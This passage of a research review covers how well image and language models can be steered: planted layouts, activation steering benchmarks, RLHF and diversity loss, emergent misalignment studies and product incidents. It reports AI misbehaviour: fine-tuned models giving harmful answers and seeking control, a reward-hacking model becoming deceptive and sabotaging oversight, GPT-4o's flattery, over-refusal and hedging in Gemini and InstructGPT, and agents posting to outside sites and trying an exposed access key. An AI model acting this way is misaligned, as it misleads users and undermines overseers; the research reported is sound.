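Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large numbers of objects if they come as a layout. Yue and Vance took an object from one of the model's own pictures, copied it into a grid with the requested number of places, and mixed the grid with noise:

starting point = 0.091 × encoded grid + 0.909 × noise

The unchanged model then ran the last 31 of its 40 steps with an ordinary prompt. People counted the requested number of objects in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The grid worked better the more it resembled the object. By the detector's count, pictures had the right number 24% of the time with a grid of plain ellipses and 52% with a grid of the object itself. Describing the grid in words, as in "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", hardly helped.

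The model can therefore draw twenty separate objects in one picture, so its failure with the prompt alone is at least partly a failure of control. But the grid sets the number and positions of the objects, and the model only has to turn faint copies into finished objects. The experiment doesn't show that the model could plan such a layout itself.

Whether the 59% counts as evidence of a steerability gap also depends on what the user is allowed to do. Ordinary random noise almost never contains a faint grid of twenty cribs, so someone with only a text box and a choice of seeds may have no practical way to get the picture. Even the best of four attempts was right at most 6.2% of the time. Someone who can supply a layout has a much better chance. When the researchers supplied the same grids as boxes, GLIGEN drew the right number 46% of the time, and a similar system, InstanceAssemble, did so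 68% of the time.

The planted grid mostly controls how many objects appear, while the prompt mostly controls what they are. When the prompt and the grid gave different numbers, three models followed the prompt in at most 3.5% of pictures and kept the grid's number in 50% to 64%, after allowing for chance. When the prompt named another object of a similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object 75% of the time. Planting a grid also lowers picture quality, so the researchers recommend it for testing models, not as a product feature.

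### Concepts that a prompt cannot reach

Outsiders cannot check how often a combination appeared in a commercial image model's training data. Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, avoided this problem by training small models on pictures they made themselves. Each picture shows one colored shape partly covering another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The two shapes always differ in color, so three shapes and three colors give 54 combinations.

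The researchers compared prompting with steering, which meant adding a list of numbers, v, to the model's internal values. One version added v to the encoded prompt, and the other added it to the narrowest layer of the image network. To find v, they added noise to pictures of the target combination and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusted v until the network predicted that noise as well as possible. They then measured how often the generated pictures showed the target combination.

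With all combinations equally common, prompts and steering through the encoded prompt both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then damaged the training data in three ways:

- **Rare concepts.** Success fell slowly as a concept became rarer, then sharply once it appeared in less than about 1% of pictures. Steering held up better than prompting. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts failed to produce one, but steering through the encoded prompt succeeded more than half the time. The model had seen squares only at the back, where the other shape partly hid them.
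- **Linked concepts.** If the shape at the back was blue exactly when it was a circle, prompts could not separate the two. Steering often could, with moderate success.
- **Missing captions.** If the captions never mentioned the color of the shape at the back, asking for a color worked about as often as guessing. Steering did better but still failed most of the time when several attributes were missing.

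The first two results are strong evidence of a steerability gap, because the same weights produced the right picture once the input changed. The third shows a limit. Captions during training seem to help a model learn an attribute separately, so that an intervention can change it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also give examples from Stable Diffusion, in which steering improved a picture of a beaker, turned a walking person to face left and produced a rainbow in shades of gray, all from the same starting noise as the failed attempts. The method can reveal what a model is able to draw, but it needs a collection of pictures that already show the target, which a user who wants something rare may not have.

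### Adding a direction to a language model

In language models, researchers use a similar method called activation steering. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. To find a direction for a quality such as enthusiasm, the researcher runs the model on enthusiastic and unenthusiastic texts and subtracts the average activations:

v = average for texts with the quality − average for texts without it

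During generation, the software adds this direction to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). At α = 0.5, a token with activations (1.5, 4) would move to (2.5, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers per token. Other methods train v on examples, but all of them leave the model's weights unchanged.

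Unlike a prompt, this method has an adjustable strength, α, but its useful range is too limited to fully solve the calibration problem. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found that as α rises, a trait becomes stronger and then weaker. Success also varied widely with the type of behavior.

### Broad qualities and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests activation steering at three levels of detail. The broadest level sets a goal, such as making a text more redundant. The middle level specifies how, for example by rephrasing each point immediately. The most specific level requires an exact marker, such as "(i.e.,". The test covers language features, personality and sentiment, with eight concepts at each level.

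Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2, while their ordinary average is 3. The table shows overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three subject areas.

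| Method | Broad quality | Manner | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference between averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained direction (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Activation steering worked as well as a prompt for broad qualities. For exact markers, a prompt worked just as well as it had for broad qualities, but the simple method of steering was hardly better than no steering. The trained direction did better than the simple method, but it scored only about 1.0 on the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

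Raising the strength usually made the concept clearer in the answers, but beyond some point they became less fluent and less relevant to the user's question. The best overall score therefore came at a moderate strength. Exact markers often failed to appear even at a strength that damaged the text.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured what a prompt does inside a model by running the same answer with and without the prompt and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering formula makes the same change at every token. This likely explains why steering can make a whole text more cheerful but is less suited to making a particular word appear at a particular point.

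### Comparisons with ordinary prompts

Activation steering would be more useful if it could do things that prompts cannot. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model scored the answers for relevance, fluency and use of the concept. The overall score was again the harmonic mean, but on a scale from 0 to 2.

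Prompting averaged 0.89, higher than every steering method. The best steering method, a trained direction, averaged 0.54, and the simple difference between averages scored 0.24. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break activations down into many features, ideally with one meaning each. Directions taken from them scored 0.17.

The choice of concepts partly explains the large gap. The concepts came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, many of which concern particular words or symbols, and Xu and colleagues found steering weakest on narrow targets like these. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also argue that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labeled examples to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. But LoRA averaged only 0.62 in *AxBench*,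 so prompting is still ahead.

Heyman and Vandeputte did overtake it. They trained a steering method to imitate the internal effect of successful prompts, with a different strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

λ(h) is a non-negative number that a small trained formula calculates from the token's activations. When it is zero, the method does not change the token's activations. The method scored 1.12 on AxBench when applied at every layer of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.08 for prompting.

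Steering alone followed format instructions more accurately than prompting on two of four models, but on Gemma-2-9B its best accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single direction for "several sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three.

Combining a prompt with steering worked better than either alone. With the single-layer version of the method, accuracy on format instructions rose from 85.7% to 93.1% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 61.8% to 85.5% for a Mistral model of similar size. The text became slightly less coherent, most noticeably for Mistral. Steering did not change the weights, so these models could follow many format instructions that they ignored when given only the prompt.

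### The cost in other abilities

A model can score higher on the intended quality while getting worse in other ways. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and combined eleven measures of side effects such as lost knowledge, weaker mathematics and increased bias. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Prompting still isn't better for every purpose, because some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompts did. With English requests to Gemma-2-2B, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

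In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used software to choose the strongest steering settings for seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal, that kept losses on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. When Raj then tried these settings on new questions, the intended effect and the limit both held for 37.5% of the settings under the 1-point limit, 72.7% under the 3-point limit and 76.8% under the 5-point limit.

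The strictest figure probably makes steering look less reliable than it is. Raj required the pessimistic end of each estimate to stay within the limit, and each test had at most 1,500 new questions. If steering changed 4% of the answers and corrected as many as it spoiled, the margin of error alone would be about one percentage point. The results under the other limits are more informative, but all the limits apply only to what the three tests measure. Settings that passed sometimes damaged other abilities, and effects measured with multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to freely written answers.

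*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of example are clearly separated. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found no such relationship, so for now a developer has to test each direction to see whether it works.

### From small models to the largest

Most of these language models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Some evidence suggests that larger models are harder to steer from the inside. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models. This may partly reflect how the researchers set the steering strength. Activations differ in size from model to model, so the same α can have a weaker effect in one than in another.

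Larger models may also correct the effect of steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models practical questions while steering them toward unrelated topics. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered toward body positions, it began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Instructing it to get back on track when it went off-topic raised the figure to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, design or training is responsible for the difference between models.

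Prompting, by contrast, worked better in the larger model. Its AxBench score rose from about 0.7 for the 2-billion-parameter model to about 1.1 for the 9-billion-parameter one, a bigger gain than for any activation method in that comparison. Prompting's advantage over simple steering could therefore be greater in the largest models, although two sizes of one model family are weak evidence.

Size alone doesn't explain how well an image model follows a requested number. FLUX.2 klein, with 4 billion parameters, did nearly as well on numbers above ten as Qwen-Image, with 20 billion. Both use a full language model to encode the prompt, unlike the three models that did worse, but they also differ from those three in other ways, so the encoder may not be the reason. Yue and Vance did not test closed models. Benchmarks show that closed models also miscount above ten, but exact-match scores don't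 show whether they follow the number loosely or ignore it.

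## Training experiments on capability and control

Unlike activation steering, training changes a model's weights, so it affects every later output. The cleanest way to find out how training affects control is to train copies of one model differently and give them all the same prompts.

### Training on human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3. Contractors judged the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

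The training began with about 13,000 prompts paired with good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and its training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

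The function σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a contractor would prefer it 73% of the time. For a 2-point difference, it predicts 88%.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

π is the new model's probability of giving the answer, and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose an answer's probability rises from 1% to 8%. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, so the answer has to score about a point more than typical ones to justify the change. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

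This training took only about 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. The contractors found the model more useful, but its scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation fell. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by continuing to train on pretraining text at the same time, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on a few tests.

Prompting could also produce part of the improvement. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. The better of their texts raised GPT-3's win rate against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, training closed a steerability gap that a skilled user could only partly close.

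InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, though it still had trouble with several at once. It also more closely followed requests that a developer might not want it to fulfill. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful text, but much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text.

After training, InstructGPT unexpectedly followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code. But the model also began to hedge too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

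### Similar answers from the same model and from different ones

Training toward preferred answers can also make the answers more alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

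Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two models gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. The motto is weaker evidence that different developers' models converge, because both models belong to the Qwen family.

Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which explains some of the gap between a similarity of 0.8 and the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request did so, even with a sampling method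 intended to increase variety. Part of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as people have done since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers to a few prompts for comparison but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

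### When training removes variety

These studies tested only finished models, so they can't show whether training caused the similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights from every stage of training. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the pretrained model.

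| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, but Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when variety disappears. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the Think model after its first stage. That starting point also gives their conclusion some support, since Instruct recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost.

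Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model was right on 56% of single attempts and Think on 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved between 94% and 97%. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of these problems, and training mainly made it more reliable. On other tasks, correct answers also became more alike. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on the instruction-following test IFEval and 38% on a set of programming problems.

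The trade-off is clearest in stories. A language model acting as judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the average difference in meaning between stories from the same prompt fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Think's wording became more varied, so it was telling similar stories in different words. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety but won only about half of the comparisons.

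A narrower range of outputs can help or harm control, depending on the user's goal. It can make the remaining outputs easier to get, as with the image model that had fewer seeds available. But someone who wants an unusual story and plans to generate twenty and choose the best will have less to choose from.

### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for being typical:

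r(x, y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the probability the pretrained model assigns to the answer, and α measures the size of the bonus. To test for such a bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to calculate the probabilities.

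With a penalty for drift like InstructGPT's, the ideal result for answers of equal quality is then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, the same as choosing among whole jokes at a temperature of 0.5. If β is 0.1 instead, the probability of the most typical joke rises to 98%. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues calculated typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

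Their own experiment also suggests that raters' taste isn't the main cause. They measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. Variety fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, describes an earlier study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training with DPO reduced it.

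Example answers can leave specific traces in a model's writing. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three in a row in which a woman named Elara vanishes and a man named Liam is left behind. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Elara is a typical name in stories by Google's Gemma models, while other models more often use Elias. Hamilton and Mimno traced a pattern of stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

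Prompting can restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues' method asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. In the Tulu experiment, this kept variety at about 30%, two thirds of the pretrained model's level. This result makes it premature to conclude, as Karouzos and colleagues do, that prompting and similar methods cannot solve the problem alone, especially since they tested only one such method, suppressing the model's written reasoning.

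The probabilities may not matter much. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the prompt asked for several jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The difference was larger for poems and stories, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the full method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

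Rewording a request helps in a similar way. When prompts in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests asked for something unexpected, the most common idea's share of classifiable metaphors fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't detectably rise, so the models may have spread their answers more evenly over much the same ideas.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

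*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the effect with 6,000 programming examples and tested whether it was specific to code. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect advice in every area caused broad misalignment and correct advice did not, so the harm came from the content of the answers rather than from further training itself.

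Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than training on obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it doesn't depend on the loss of that training. Reinforcement learning produced it too, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to copy. Rates vary widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

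These experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. They also ran a more realistic test on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

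Many studies of emergent misalignment ask models only eight to about fifty questions, and their results depend on which language model judges the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no effect.

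Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviors had changed. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A developer who knows only the overall rate therefore doesn't know which behaviors to look out for. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

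### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters and became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They think the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice in one area makes it more likely to imitate a generally bad character.

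Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before training a model, they measured how close its internal activations for each of 822 test prompts were to those for the training data. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to play an evil character showed no such pattern. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that emergent misalignment is uneven and that activations from before training partly predict where it appears.

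The format of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

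The two explanations may be compatible. A feature for bad characters could produce the harmful answers, while a prompt's similarity to the training data determines whether it activates that feature. But Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the model becomes a different character regardless of the prompt.

A small number of examples can correct a misaligned model, but the correction may not last. After 120 examples of secure code, Wang and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and after 120 examples of correct health advice the rate was 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples were enough, and the model then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers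 were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so the "mirage" in the title better describes the lasting recovery than the misalignment itself.

### Intended and unintended changes

In each of these experiments, training made the rewarded or demonstrated outputs more likely, but it also changed things the trainers had not chosen to change.

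| Training | Intended change | Other changes | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Answers that contractors prefer | Hedging, lower scores on some tests, instruction-following in other languages | Continued training on pretraining text, for the test scores |
| Post-training of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 | Better and more reliable answers | Less variety | Broader training data, or prompts that ask for several answers |
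| Bad code or advice | Bad answers in one area | Harmful answers in other areas | Training on correct answers |

Developers depend on training to spread beyond its examples, so they can't simply prevent it from doing so. InstructGPT would have been far less useful if it had followed instructions only on subjects the contractors had covered. Because of the same tendency, training on bad advice about car maintenance can affect answers about money. Even training aimed directly at control can leave side effects in place, as Chang and colleagues found when they penalized steering error.

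The remedies also depend on someone noticing the problem. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature for bad characters was already more active with only 5% bad examples, but the test of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

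## Records from released products and professional productions

Developers test models before release, but some problems appear only when many people use them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method for finding such problems at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model studies how users respond and works out what went wrong. One of the company's most detailed investigations began more simply, with complaints from users and a researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins in a model's responses.

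### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in harmless metaphors. The company didn't find this alarming at the time.

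The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which came with an instruction to be playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI then compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, one reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. If the words had not affected the scores, the figure would have been about 50%. OpenAI had not meant to reward mentions of goblins, but a creature metaphor is evidently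 an easy way to sound playful.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as goblin mentions rose in responses with the instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning a goblin doubled from 5% to 10%, the share elsewhere might double from 0.1% to 0.2%. This is a mild version of what happened in the training experiments, where bad advice on one subject affected answers on others.

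The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some outputs as example answers in later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. (Most of the frogs were relevant.)

| When | What OpenAI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | Withdrew the Nerdy personality | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
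| After finding the cause | Removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data | Too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
| During tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding product | Added an instruction against creature words | Suppressed the habit without removing it from the model |

The instruction barred mention of the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it was in code OpenAI had made public. People were already discussing it when OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

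The scores are strong evidence that the reward favored goblins. To measure how much the reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without it, and it reports no such comparison. The fall in mentions in March doesn't measure this either, because OpenAI attributes it to withdrawing the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instruction.

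### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI could track mentions of goblins by counting words, but flattery is harder to measure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

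For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score it three points below. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though the scores are the same.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the user trial. By Sunday the decision had clearly been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

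The trial probably showed accurately what users liked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models' writing habits and flattery, summarizes experiments with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Advice that validated the participants made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. A company that trains on such ratings could satisfy its users in the short term and still get a model it didn't want.

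OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the update without the user ratings. But a training experiment in the same review makes it more plausible that ordinary tests would miss such a change. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and they affirmed false beliefs more often, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

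After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Anthropic also measures flattery, and Wu and colleagues report its results from about 4,000 automated investigations per model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

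### Gemini's historical images

Google had a more visible failure in February 2024, when historically inaccurate images of people made by its Gemini app spread online. The app had been able to create images of people for about three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to show white people.

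*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation of the feature's errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning also affected prompts whose historical setting made such a range inaccurate. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

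The tuning was supposed to fill in what a prompt left open, but it overrode what the prompt said or implied. Raghavan doesn't explain whether Google had changed the model's weights or had software rewrite the prompts, so it's unclear which caused the problem. Hidden prompt rewriting did make DALL-E 3 less useful in Jahani and colleagues' experiment.

The fix was crude because it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Google made the change on the Thursday after the pictures went viral and promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

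### Which problems become public

In all three cases, users noticed the problem before the company explained it. Developers have less reason to describe problems that outsiders haven't seen. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers an episode OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. The company acknowledged this in September 2026, after researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki.

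Later that month, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed them. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six incidents, which include a made-up citation and an attempt to use an exposed access key. The framework should make the public record less selective, although OpenAI can still report only the problems it notices.

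Users' own reports can suggest what to test, but they have a different weakness. They can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there were for each complaint. For their review of verbal tics, Wu and colleagues collected 28 public discussions and personal reviews. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose dense and tiring, while others praised Claude Opus 5.5 for writing more clearly than its predecessor.

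The product may also change while people are discussing it. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it replaced the model with a version less prone to repeating the same action, under the same name, so two people who compared their experiences that week could have been using different models.

### *Air Head* and an early version of Sora

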